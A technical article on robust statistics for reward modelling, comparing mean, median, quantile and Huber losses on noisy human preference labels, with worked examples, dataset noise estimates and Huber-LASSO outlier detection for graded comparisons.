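# Robust pairwise losses for noisy human preference labels: median, quantile and Huber losses in reward modelling

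## Noisy comparisons and the loss that fits a reward model to them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers train it on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, then train a language model to produce responses with higher rewards. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is used for tasks where no automatic test can determine whether an answer is good, such as writing an engaging story, replying tactfully, or refusing a request when appropriate.

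Some judgements are bad because raters hurry, misread, or answer a question on which they have no view. Training turns judgements into rewards by minimising a loss, a function that penalises every mismatch between the model's scores and a recorded judgement. The shape of that function determines how much one odd judgement can shift the rewards. Robust statistics, which Peter Huber and Frank Hampel pioneered in the 1960s, addresses the same problem for averages and regressions. Its standard tools are the median, other quantiles and the Huber loss. They only partly apply to comparisons, because many comparisons record no number.

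### How raters record a comparison

An A-or-B label records only which response the annotator preferred. HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic released in 2022, has 160,800 training pairs labeled this way.

A graded comparison also records how much better the preferred response is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 40,476 graded comparisons from more than 6,400 raters. Three to five people independently rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team then kept the three ratings closest to one another, discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. This process removes most outlier ratings before anyone trains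 on the data.

Comparisons can also come from scores for single responses. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored the answers of 17 language models one by one. Subtracting two scores gives a graded comparison, and keeping only the sign of the difference gives an A-or-B label.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the logistic loss

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. It assumes that raters prefer response A to response B with probability

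P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

The margin m is the reward of the response labelled better minus the reward of the response labelled worse. The loss for one label is −log σ(m), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. The loss is 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.69 at a margin of 0, and 3.05 at a margin of −3, where the model's rewards contradict the label. Training follows the slope of the loss, −σ(−m), whose size is 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 at those three margins and never exceeds 1. At a margin of −3, a label to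 which the model gives a low probability therefore pulls on the margin about twenty times as hard as a label at a margin of 3, which the model already predicts with confidence.

If a share p of raters prefers A to B and d = r(A) − r(B), the average slope of the loss with respect to d is −p·σ(−d) + (1 − p)·σ(d), which simplifies to σ(d) − p. The slope is zero when σ(d) = p, so the fitted reward difference is d = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of a rater preferring A.

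### Why experiments with DPO count as evidence

Many recent experiments on noisy labels train no separate reward model. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons directly. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, lay out the connection. In RLHF the language model, or policy π, maximises its expected reward minus β times its divergence from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The solution of that problem ties rewards to probabilities, so one can read an implied reward off any policy:

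r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)).

A response has a high implied reward if the trained model gives it much more probability than the reference model does. DPO puts this reward into the same loss, −log σ(m), and trains π to minimize the loss.

Each label's contribution to the language model's gradient is then scaled by the same factor, σ(−m). *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) gives this gradient. A different loss changes that factor in the same way in both settings, so DPO results are relevant to reward models. The sizes of the gains may not carry over, because experimenters usually grade a DPO run by the text the model generates, which also depends on the reference model.

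### Kinds of noise

Experiments mostly use uniform flips because they are easy to make. For example, *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps the winner and loser in each training pair with the same probability, set at 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30%, and trains every method on the same corrupted copy of the data.

Flips can also be one-sided, as when a rater favours whichever response comes first. Nishimori and colleagues show that randomly shuffling the order within each pair turns one-sided noise into uniform noise at the average rate. If the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and raters label all of those correctly but get half of the others wrong, shuffling gives a uniform rate of 10%. Shuffling does not remove a bias towards a property of the text itself, such as length.

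People also make more errors when two responses are close in quality. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs a second time after three days, on a five-point scale. They picked the same side in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first answered "much better" and 58.6% where they had answered "slightly better". With so few pairs, that gap could be due to chance, and a second answer of "about the same" counted as a change. Errors near ties do limited harm because the Bradley-Terry model already predicts split votes on close pairs, such as 55 to 45 when the rewards differ by 0.2.

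Raters can answer carelessly on any pair, including one with an obvious winner. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same item twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a set of ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 cases (19.9%). One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, the count was 240 of 673 (35.7%), but that overstates the inconsistency because four of the seven prompt pairs differ in harmfulness. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the repeat ratings differed by more than 15 points. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, a bias that adding more such raters would not cancel.

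A malicious rater can choose which pairs to mislabel, so a few bad labels can do more damage than the same number of random errors. No one has measured malice in public preference data, and auditing the labels cannot show whether an error was malicious or careless. Some labels that look like errors honestly reflect different tastes or values.

### How much noise the public datasets contain

Having two people judge the same pair gives an estimate of label noise. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks, experts compared deliverables from their own occupation, spent over an hour on each comparison, and agreed with one another 71% of the time. The human raters in *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs. UltraFeedback's AI labels matched human judgement in 59–68% of cases. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025)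 cites this figure to explain why a separately trained reward model disagrees with many of the recorded orderings.

If every pair had a right answer and two raters erred independently at the same rate e, they would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Under these assumptions, 71% agreement implies that each rater errs about 18% of the time, and 80% agreement implies about 11%. The true error rate would be lower if some disagreements reflected differences in taste, and higher if raters tended to make the same mistakes.

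For graded ratings, dataset builders usually report a weighted kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference after removing outlier ratings and contested pairs. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset from the same line, such filtering raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706, when the team dropped untrusted raters and kept the three closest ratings per item. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept every rating and found a kappa of 0.389 for preferences in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair.

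Other researchers estimate the share of wrong labels directly, and their estimates for HH-RLHF vary widely. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro inspect random pairs, each next to a similar pair that seemed to contradict it. Gemini judged the label wrong in 14.9% of the random training pairs and 18.4% of the random test pairs. The number of errors found depends heavily on the judge. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test split overall, but when two other AI models reviewed the same material, at least two of the three agreed on 118 errors and all three agreed on only 38.

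Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a trained classifier's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP, a dataset built from online forums. The HH-RLHF count covers 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so the program apparently assessed responses individually rather than in pairs. The label on a mediocre answer that beat a worse one would then look wrong, so 39% is probably much too high. The loss that Fujisawa and colleagues propose yields an estimate near 25%.

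Artificial flips add to the errors already in a dataset. If 15% of labels are already wrong and an experimenter flips 30% of all labels at random, the final error rate is 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.15, or 36%.

### What uniform flips do to the margin

Robust statistics describes bad data as contamination, in which a share 1 − ε of the observations comes from the source of interest and a share ε from another source. For uniform flips, the other source is the same comparisons with winner and loser swapped. If a share p of raters prefers A, the share of labels that favour A becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

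Take a pair on which 90% of raters prefer A. Clean labels give a reward difference of log 9 = 2.20. With 30% of labels flipped, A wins in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of labels, and the difference falls to log(0.66/0.34) = 0.66. Other pairs shrink by other amounts:

| Raters who prefer A | Reward difference, clean labels | Labels for A after 30% flips | Reward difference, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
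| 60% | 0.41 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 69.6% | 0.83 |

The noisy difference cannot exceed log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, however lopsided the true vote is. Strong preferences shrink the most, so little separates a 90% pair from a 99% pair. The order within each pair stays the same, because a share above one half remains so for any flip rate below 50%.

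Nishimori and colleagues prove that a policy trained on any reward that ranks all responses correctly earns more true reward, on average, than the reference model, though it may still earn much less than it could. The optimal RLHF policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A over B by e^(d/β). With β = 1, that factor is 9 for the clean labels in the example and 1.9 for the noisy ones.

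### Where the harm comes from

The order is guaranteed to hold only if the model can fit any reward difference to each pair, every pair has unlimited labels, and the flip rate is the same for all pairs. Real training runs meet none of these conditions.

A pair often has only one label. If 90% of raters prefer A, that label is wrong a tenth of the time, or about a third of the time if 30% of labels are flipped. Taking the majority of three labels cuts the first error rate to 3% but the second only to 27%. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, split a neural reward model's error into a part due to the finite sample and a part due to what the network cannot represent. They then bound the true reward lost by always picking the response with the highest score. The bound grows with E^(1/(3 − 2α)), where E is the squared error of the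 learned rewards and α rises from 0 to 1 as narrow wins for the best response become rarer. Ignoring constants, E = 0.01 gives 0.22 at α = 0 and 0.10 at α = 0.5. The same reward error therefore gives a smaller bound when votes are clear, but flips push every vote closer to a tie.

Noise in real data also varies from item to item, and Pan and colleagues base their method on this variation. An average flip rate of 10% can hide a topic on which raters get 60% of labels wrong. On that topic, a pair with a true vote of 90% for A gets only 42% of its labels for A, so the logistic loss learns the wrong order even with unlimited data.

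A wrong label on one pair can make a restricted reward model misrank other pairs. Suppose the reward is w times a feature of the text, and training fits only w. Nine pairs differ by 1 in the feature and have correct labels that favour more of it. A tenth pair differs by 10 and has a wrong label that favours less of it. At w = 0, the loss on each pair has a slope of magnitude 0.5 in its margin, so the nine correct labels contribute a total gradient of 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 towards a higher w, and the wrong label contributes 10 × 0.5 = 5 towards a lower one. The fitted w is about −0.02, so the model ranks all nine correctly labelled pairs the wrong way round.

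### Influence and breakdown point

Robust statistics has two standard measures of such damage, and *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) defines both formally. The influence of an observation is the rate at which the fitted result moves as one adds a tiny share of contamination at that point. The breakdown point is the smallest share of observations that can move the result arbitrarily far when replaced by arbitrarily bad ones. An average of a hundred numbers has a breakdown point of 1/100, because changing a single number enough can move the average any distance. For an estimate of a typical value, the highest breakdown point one can expect is one half.

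When an estimate minimises an average loss, each observation's influence is proportional to the slope of the loss at that observation. With graded comparisons, the slope depends on the residual, which is the recorded difference minus the predicted one. Under squared loss, the slope is proportional to the residual, so a rating twice as far off has twice the influence. With A-or-B labels, the slope depends on the margin, and under the logistic loss its magnitude never exceeds 1. Marusic and colleagues note that a bounded slope guarantees a breakdown point of one half when estimating a single typical value. This guarantee generally doesn't hold with several parameters, and the ten pairs above show that a label can still badly distort the estimate when the feature behind it is large, even if the slope in the margin is bounded.

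Bad labels tend to fall where the logistic loss is steep. Song and colleagues tracked labels that their AI judge had confirmed as contradictory during a DPO run on HH-RLHF. About 59% of them had negative margins, where the slope is above 0.5, compared with 29% of a clean control group. A loss that reduces the influence of labels with negative margins will also reduce the influence of the clean labels that have them.

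## What the mean, the median, a quantile and the Huber loss each settle on

Losses are easiest to compare on a single pair of responses that several people have rated. The fitted reward difference for that pair, written a below, can then take any value, so the loss alone determines the result. Suppose five raters compare responses A and B on a scale from −3 (B is much better) to 3 (A is much better), and give −3, 1, 1, 2 and 2. We can't tell from the ratings whether the person who gave −3 mixed up the two responses or spotted an error that the other four missed.

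### How the raters' pulls balance

A rating x has the residual u = x − a, and its pull on a is the slope of the loss at u. A positive pull raises a and a negative pull lowers it. The pulls add up to zero at the optimum, since otherwise a small change in a would lower the total loss.

Under squared error, u²/2, the pull is u. The five pulls add up to 3 − 5a, which is zero at the mean, a = 0.6. The rating of −3 lies 3.6 below the mean and offsets the other four, which lie a combined 3.6 above it.

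Under absolute error, |u|, each rating above or below a pulls a towards itself with strength 1, however far away it is. The pulls balance at the median, which is 1 here. A rating equal to a is at the corner of the loss and can supply any pull between −1 and 1. In the example, the two 2s pull up with a total strength of 2, the −3 pulls down with strength 1, and the two ratings at 1 together supply the −1 needed for balance.

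The quantile or pinball loss weights upward and downward pulls differently. It equals τu for a rating above a and (1 − τ)|u| for one below, where τ is between 0 and 1. The pulls balance when τ times the share of ratings above a equals (1 − τ) times the share below, which happens when the share below is τ. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, derives the same condition by differentiating the expected loss. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error, so the optimum is the median. With τ = 0.1, at any a between −3 and 1, four ratings together pull up by 0.4 and one pulls down by 0.9, so the optimum is −3, the outlier.

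The Huber loss is u²/2 for residuals up to a threshold λ and λ|u| − λ²/2 beyond it. Its pull equals the residual, capped at λ in either direction. With λ = 1, suppose that only the −3 reaches the cap. The balance is then

−1 + 2(1 − a) + 2(2 − a) = 0,

which gives a = 1.25. The other four residuals are −0.25 and 0.75, so the supposition holds. One gets the same answer by moving the outlier to 0.25, a distance λ below the fitted value, and taking the ordinary mean of the five numbers.

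If a typing error turns the −3 into −30, only the mean and the low quantile change:

| Loss | Pull of one rating | Result for −3, 1, 1, 2, 2 | Result for −30, 1, 1, 2, 2 | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | u | 0.6 | −4.8 | 0 |
| Absolute | +1 or −1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Quantile, τ = 0.1 | +0.1 or −0.9 | −3 | −30 | 0.1 |
| Huber, λ = 1 | u, capped at ±1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1/2 |

The Huber loss approaches absolute error (up to a constant factor) as λ shrinks and becomes squared error once λ exceeds every residual. Its optimum can still lie outside the range between the median and the mean. In the example, it rises from the median of 1 to 1.33 as λ goes from 0 to 2/3, then falls as (6 − λ)/4 until it reaches the mean of 0.6 at λ = 3.6. It rises at first because, when λ is below 2/3, the cap limits the pull of the 2s as well as that of the outlier.

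### Where these losses come from

Absolute error is the older idea. Koenker writes that Boscovich, and later Laplace, fitted lines in the eighteenth century by minimising absolute residuals while requiring the residuals to average zero. Edgeworth dropped that requirement in 1888. The method was then largely neglected until the 1950s, when researchers recognised it as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem with standard solution methods.

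Peter Huber introduced the capped loss in 1964 to estimate the centre of a set of numbers that mostly follow a normal distribution but include a share ε of gross errors from an unknown source. If those errors are symmetric around the centre, his loss gives the smallest worst-case variance in large samples. The best λ falls as errors become more common, from 1.40 standard deviations of the good data at 5% errors to 1.14 at 10% and 0.86 at 20%.

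*Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extends the minimisation that yields an ordinary quantile to a linear model, in which the fitted value depends on measured features. Reward modelling takes this idea further by fitting one scoring function to many pairs at once.

### How far bad ratings can move each result

In Marusic and colleagues' general formula, a rating's influence is its pull divided by the rate at which the average pull changes as the fitted value moves. For the mean, that rate is 1, so influence equals the residual and has no limit. For the Huber loss, the rate is the share of ratings within λ of the fitted value. For the τ-quantile, the rate is f, the density of ratings at that quantile, so each rating above it has influence τ/f and each rating below it −(1 − τ)/f.

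In the five-rater example, four ratings lie within 1 of the Huber value, so raising one of the 2s to 2.2 raises that value by 0.2/4, or 0.05. Lowering the outlier further has no effect, but deleting it would raise the Huber value from 1.25 to 1.5, because these losses limit an outlier's influence without removing it.

The breakdown points in the table follow from the same balance. Suppose m of n ratings are bad and lie far below the rest. For the estimate a to follow them down, it has to pass below all n − m good ratings. Under absolute error, the good ratings then pull a up with strength n − m and the bad ones pull it down with strength m, so the bad ratings can carry a with them once they make up half the total. The Huber loss multiplies both strengths by λ, so the threshold is still half. Under the quantile loss, the strengths are τ(n − m) upwards and (1 − τ)m downwards, so a share τ of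 bad ratings is enough. If the bad ratings lie far above the rest, the required share is 1 − τ. The breakdown point is the smaller of the two, min(τ, 1 − τ). For the mean it is 1/n, which approaches zero as the number of raters grows.

Low ratings can move a low quantile much more easily than high ratings can. With ten raters or fewer, a single very low rating can set the 10% quantile, while pushing it up without limit requires control of 90% of the ratings. A low quantile therefore suits a developer who worries mainly about raters who praise bad answers, but it is a very poor choice for one who worries about unfair low ratings.

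Real rating scales have ends, so no rating can move the mean arbitrarily far. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, propose a measure better suited to this case. They ask what share of the observations someone would have to change to move an estimate by a chosen amount, and conversely how far an estimate can move when someone changes m observations. Applied to the five ratings, with every new rating confined to the scale from −3 to 3, the largest possible moves are:

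| Ratings changed | Mean | Median | Huber (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Two | 2.0 | 4 | 3.58 |

Changing one rating moves the mean the most. Changing both 2s to −3 leaves three ratings of −3 and two of 1, so the median drops to −3, while the mean drops only to −1.4. Once bad ratings form a majority, the robust estimates follow them more closely than the mean does.

For a reward model, the most important threshold is zero, where the preferred response changes. Changing one rating from 2 to −3 moves the mean from 0.6 to −0.4, which makes B the preferred response. The median and the Huber value stay positive after any single change, and it takes two changes to make them negative. By Ke and Avella Medina's measure, reversing the preference requires changing 20% of the ratings under squared error and 40% under the median and Huber losses.

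Quantiles have another advantage for ratings, which are ordered categories with numbers attached. Koenker points out that if an increasing function is applied to the data, the quantiles change by the same function. If the scale had used −7 and 7 for "much better" instead of −3 and 3, the median of the five ratings would still be 1 ("slightly better", in HelpSteer3-Preference's terms). The mean would be −0.2, so which response wins would depend on the choice of numbers. The Huber value would also stay at 1.25, but only because the relabelled rating already lies beyond the cap, and relabelling the 2s would change it.

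### The cost in accuracy

Limiting the influence of outliers wastes some information when there are none. If ratings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean of n ratings has variance σ²/n. In large samples the τ-quantile has variance τ(1 − τ)/(nf²), where f is again the density at the quantile. For the median of normal data this is πσ²/(2n), or 1.57 times the variance of the mean. A developer who uses the median would therefore need 157 raters to match the accuracy of the mean of 100. With five raters the ratio is slightly lower, at 1.43.

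A modest share of very noisy ratings reverses the comparison. The next table gives large-sample variances in units of σ²/n, with the Huber threshold set to σ. In the second row, a randomly chosen 10% of ratings have five times the usual standard deviation.

| Ratings | Mean | Median | Huber (λ = σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All normal | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.11 |
| 10% with five times the spread | 3.40 | 1.86 | 1.39 |

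The Huber loss loses about a tenth of the accuracy on clean data but is the most accurate on contaminated data. Ratings from −3 to 3 cannot produce such long tails unless the honest ratings cluster tightly, so the gain on real scales is probably smaller than in the second row. Symmetric errors also make the mean look better than it is, because they add noise without bias. When careless raters all err in the same direction, all these estimates shift, and the mean can shift the most.

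### Optima that are not unique, and ratings at both ends

Absolute error can have many optima. Without the outlier, the example's ratings are 1, 1, 2 and 2, and every value from 1 to 2 gives the same total loss. Statisticians choose among these values by convention. The usual rule for a quantile, given by Koenker, is to take the smallest, while most software computes a median by averaging the two middle ratings. Gradient descent follows neither rule and can stop anywhere in the range, depending on where it started. Other quantiles have the same problem. The 20% quantile of −3, 1, 1, 2, 2 can be anything from −3 to 1, a range that covers both possible winners.

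The Huber loss has a single optimum only if some ratings lie within λ of the fitted value. For the ratings −3, −3, 3 and 3 with λ = 1, the gradients cancel everywhere between −2 and 2, so every value in that range is optimal. Squared error always has a single optimum, which is 0 for these ratings.

Ratings that pile up at both ends make the median unstable even when it is unique. If two of five raters give a 1 and three give a 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, the median is 5. If one rater then switches from 5 to 1, the median falls to 1, the Huber value with λ = 1 falls from 4.33 to 1.67, and the mean falls only from 3.4 to 2.6. The median jumps because, by the influence formula, its influence is inversely proportional to the density near the middle of the data, which is close to zero here. A breakdown point of one half gives little protection when honest ratings are already split almost in half.

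Ratings do sometimes pile up at both ends of a scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate questions about research papers from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the text. A quarter of the way through the annotation, more than 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5, and the study switched to yes-or-no ratings. That figure pools many questions, so it doesn't show how often raters split on the same one. If raters agreed that some questions were excellent and others poor, the pooled ratings would have two peaks while each question's median stayed stable. One therefore has to look at the spread of ratings within each item before using a median.

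### What happens with A-or-B labels

An A-or-B label is 1 if the rater prefers A and 0 if the rater prefers B. The mean of these labels is A's share of the vote, and the median is the majority's label. In the example, keeping only the signs gives four votes for A and one for B, so the mean is 0.8 and the median is 1. The median is 1 whether A wins by 3 to 2 or by 5 to 0, so it doesn't show how strongly the group favoured A.

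Other quantiles act as supermajority rules. The 10% quantile, for example, equals 1 only if more than 90% of raters prefer A. The Huber loss gives a value between the vote share and the majority winner. For a vote of 4 to 1, it settles on 0.875 when λ = 0.5, and on the vote share of 0.8 when λ is at least 0.8, because the cap then has no effect. Absolute error on a model's predicted probability has the same all-or-nothing optimum as the median, which matters for the losses that ignore very unlikely labels.

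Taking the majority before training also changes what the Bradley-Terry model learns. With five separate labels split 4 to 1 in favour of A, the logistic loss is lowest at a reward difference of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. With a single majority label for A, whether the majority was narrow or unanimous, the loss for that pair has no finite optimum. The difference keeps growing until training ends, or until a penalty on large rewards or the fit to other pairs stops it.

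Taking the majority label removes the shrinkage that uniform flips cause. If 30% of labels are flipped, A's expected share falls from 90% to 66%, but A still has a majority, so with enough raters the median recovers the clean answer exactly. With only five such noisy labels, the majority is wrong about 22% of the time. Most preference datasets have fewer than five labels per pair, and with one label the mean and the median are the same.

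No A-or-B label can be more extreme than another, so one vote among n can change the vote share by at most 1/n. The resulting change in the optimal reward difference has no such limit. If the dissenting rater in the example switches to A, the vote share rises from 0.8 to 1 and the unrestricted optimal reward difference rises from 1.39 to infinity.

### Mean against median on real ratings

*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the choice between mean and median matters for a ranking based on human ratings. The benchmark tests whether AI-generated videos obey physical laws. Eight video models each produced one clip for each of 250 prompts, and people rated the 2,000 clips from 1 to 5 on general quality and on the laws that applied, such as gravity or reflection. The published score averages each clip's ratings across raters, then averages across clips. The check replaced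 the mean across raters with the median and changed nothing else.

None of the eight models changed rank, and their overall scores moved by between −0.021 and +0.019. The raters did sometimes disagree. When two raters each compared clips made from the same prompt, they favoured the same one 73% of the time, excluding ties.

The check is weaker than it looks, because most clips had too few ratings for the median to differ from the mean. After quality control, 4,576 complete sets of ratings remained, or about 2.3 per clip. The median of two ratings, as usually computed, equals their mean. Of the 2,000 clips, 1,831 still had at least two raters, which leaves enough ratings for at most 914 clips to have had three or more. Averaging across 250 prompts also reduces any remaining differences. The top two models were 0.002 apart, far less than the largest shift, and kept their order because the leader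 gained 0.019 from the switch while the runner-up gained 0.006.

Removing careless raters had a larger effect. Lin and colleagues dropped 107 of their 459 annotators for signs such as identical scores throughout, very short viewing times and large disagreement with others. This changed the models' average scores on the general questions by 0.06 on average and by up to 0.11. The comparison is rough because those figures cover only part of the overall score, but it suggests that the median had little left to correct.

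*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a median without testing it against the mean. Three language models judged how large and how certain the quality gap was in each of 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs, and each judge answered three differently worded prompts. For each judge, the method converts the median answer into β, the setting that scales the implied reward in DPO, and then averages β over the judges. If one judge's answers are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, the median of 0.7 gives β = 0.219, whereas the mean would give 0.174. An odd answer to one prompt has limited effect, but a judge that is wrong on all three prompts still has a one-third weight in the final β.

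He and colleagues tried the combined method on three base models. On all three, it scored slightly below ordinary DPO with a tuned β, by 0.06 to 0.63 percentage points in length-adjusted win rate. They didn't test a version that averaged over the prompts instead of taking the median, so the results don't show whether the median helped.

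## The Huber loss on graded comparisons

A rating of one pair also carries information about other pairs. If raters put A ahead of B by 1 and B ahead of C by 1, a rating of C ahead of A by 3 is suspect, even if nobody else has compared A with C. We can use this information by giving each response its own reward and fitting all the rewards together. A robust loss can then identify outlying ratings even on pairs that only one person rated, which a median cannot do.

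### Fitting rewards to many pairs

The usual linear model for graded comparisons is

y = r(i) − r(j) + ε + γ,

where y is the recorded difference between responses i and j, ε is ordinary noise, and γ is an error that is zero for most comparisons and large for a few outliers. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced HodgeRank, which ignores γ and fits the rewards by least squares. The method is still in use. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes it among its ways of ranking language models, with each pair's share of wins minus its share of losses as the recorded difference.

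Only differences between rewards matter, so one can shift them all by the same amount so that they add up to zero. If raters compare every pair equally often, the least-squares reward of a response is then its average recorded lead over all the responses, including a lead of 0 over itself.

Suppose four responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Raters compare each of the six pairs once and record every difference correctly, except that the rater comparing A with D mixes them up and enters −3 instead of 3. The last two columns of the table show the robust fits discussed below.

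| Response | True reward | Least squares | Huber, λ = 0.5 | Least squares without the A–D rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | −1.5 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.5 |

The single error makes least squares rank B first and C last, with A and D tied. The bad rating has a residual of −3, and the four correct ratings that involve either A or D have residuals of 1.5, so they look wrong too.

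Adding up the leads around loops of comparisons shows where the error lies. Leads that come from a single set of rewards sum to zero around any loop. The leads of A over B, B over D and D over A sum to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and the loop through A, C and D also gives 6. The loops through A, B, C and through B, C, D give 0. Only the A–D rating is in both inconsistent loops and neither consistent one.

HodgeRank is named after Hodge theory, a branch of geometry that supplies the general version of this argument. Any set of recorded differences splits into a part that some set of rewards reproduces exactly and a remainder made up of loops. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the remainder to judge whether a ranking makes sense. In the example, the remainder accounts for 90% of the sum of squared ratings. Jiang and colleagues also warn that loops aren't always errors, since majorities can prefer a to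 b, b to c and c to a even when every voter is consistent.

Absolute error has been proposed as a more robust alternative to squared error, but it was applied after averaging the raters' scores for each pair. Averaging first doesn't change a least-squares fit if each pair is weighted by its number of ratings. It does change the fit under a robust loss, because an outlier rater shifts the average before the loss is applied. The robust loss therefore needs to be applied to each rater's comparison separately.

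### The Huber loss as least squares with corrections

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, do this with the Huber loss. They use an equivalent form of it that also identifies the outliers. Each comparison gets its own correction γ, and the fit chooses the rewards and corrections that minimise the sum over all comparisons of

½(u − γ)² + λ|γ|,

where u is the residual before correction. To see why this is the Huber loss, hold the rewards fixed and find the best correction for one comparison:

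1. For a positive γ, the slope of the expression is γ − u + λ. It is zero at γ = u − λ, which is positive only if u exceeds λ.
2. By symmetry, the best correction is u + λ if u is below −λ.
3. If u lies between −λ and λ, any correction adds more to the penalty than it removes from the squared error, so the best γ is 0.
4. Substituting these values back gives u²/2 for residuals within λ. Beyond λ, it gives λ²/2 + λ(|u| − λ), which equals λ|u| − λ²/2.

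Step 4 gives exactly the two branches of the Huber loss, so both forms produce the same rewards. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) proves a version of this equivalence that also estimates the noise scale, extending earlier results by Gannaz and Antoniadis. Xu and colleagues call their method Huber-LASSO because the LASSO is least squares with a penalty on absolute values. This penalty keeps small corrections at exactly zero, whereas a squared penalty would give almost every comparison a correction.

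With λ = 0.5, the A–D rating in the example has a residual of −5.5 and a correction of −5. No other residual exceeds 0.25 in magnitude, so no other comparison gets a correction. The fit restores the right order and identifies the bad rating. In the earlier five-rater example, moving the outlier from −3 to 0.25 is likewise equivalent to subtracting a correction of −3.25.

Xu and colleagues prove that the method can identify every outlier without flagging any correct comparison, with probability close to 1. This requires enough well-connected comparisons and outliers that are large relative to the noise. If some outliers are too small, the chance of complete success falls below one half.

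### Choosing λ

The best λ for estimating rewards accurately differs from the best λ for identifying outliers. Huber suggested setting λ to 1.35 times the standard deviation of the noise, which keeps about 95% of the accuracy of least squares when the noise is normal. At that setting, however, normal noise alone pushes about 18% of correct comparisons past the threshold, so a non-zero correction is weak evidence of an error.

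To detect outliers, She and Owen start from a threshold of σ√(2 log n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of comparisons. This is 3.7σ for 1,000 comparisons and 4.6σ for 40,000. At 3.7σ, 1,000 clean comparisons would produce about 0.2 false flags on average.

Both rules require an estimate of σ, which outliers can inflate. Huber estimated σ together with the rewards, but Xu and colleagues found that this works only when outliers are rare enough. They recommend the regularisation path instead. One starts with a very large λ, lowers it gradually, and records the order in which comparisons receive corrections. The comparisons corrected first are the most suspect. In the four-response example, the A–D rating gets a correction as soon as λ drops below 3, and no other rating ever gets one. A developer can then discard, say, the first 5% of comparisons on the path,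 but has to guess what share to discard.

Ordinary cross-validation can't replace this guess. It would hold out some comparisons, fit the rest with various values of λ, and keep the value that best predicts the held-out ones. But each comparison has its own correction, and the remaining data contain no information about it, so a large error on a held-out comparison may mean that the rewards are wrong or that the comparison is an outlier. Xu and colleagues instead divide random combinations of the loop inconsistencies into training and validation sets, because every outlier affects each combination. This method can also fail when there are many small outliers.

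### Removing the remaining bias

The Huber loss limits an outlier's influence but doesn't remove it, so the fitted difference between A and D in the example is 3 − λ for any λ below 3, or 2.5 at λ = 0.5. Dropping the flagged rating and refitting by least squares gives the correct difference of 3. However, a correct comparison flagged by mistake would also lose all its influence.

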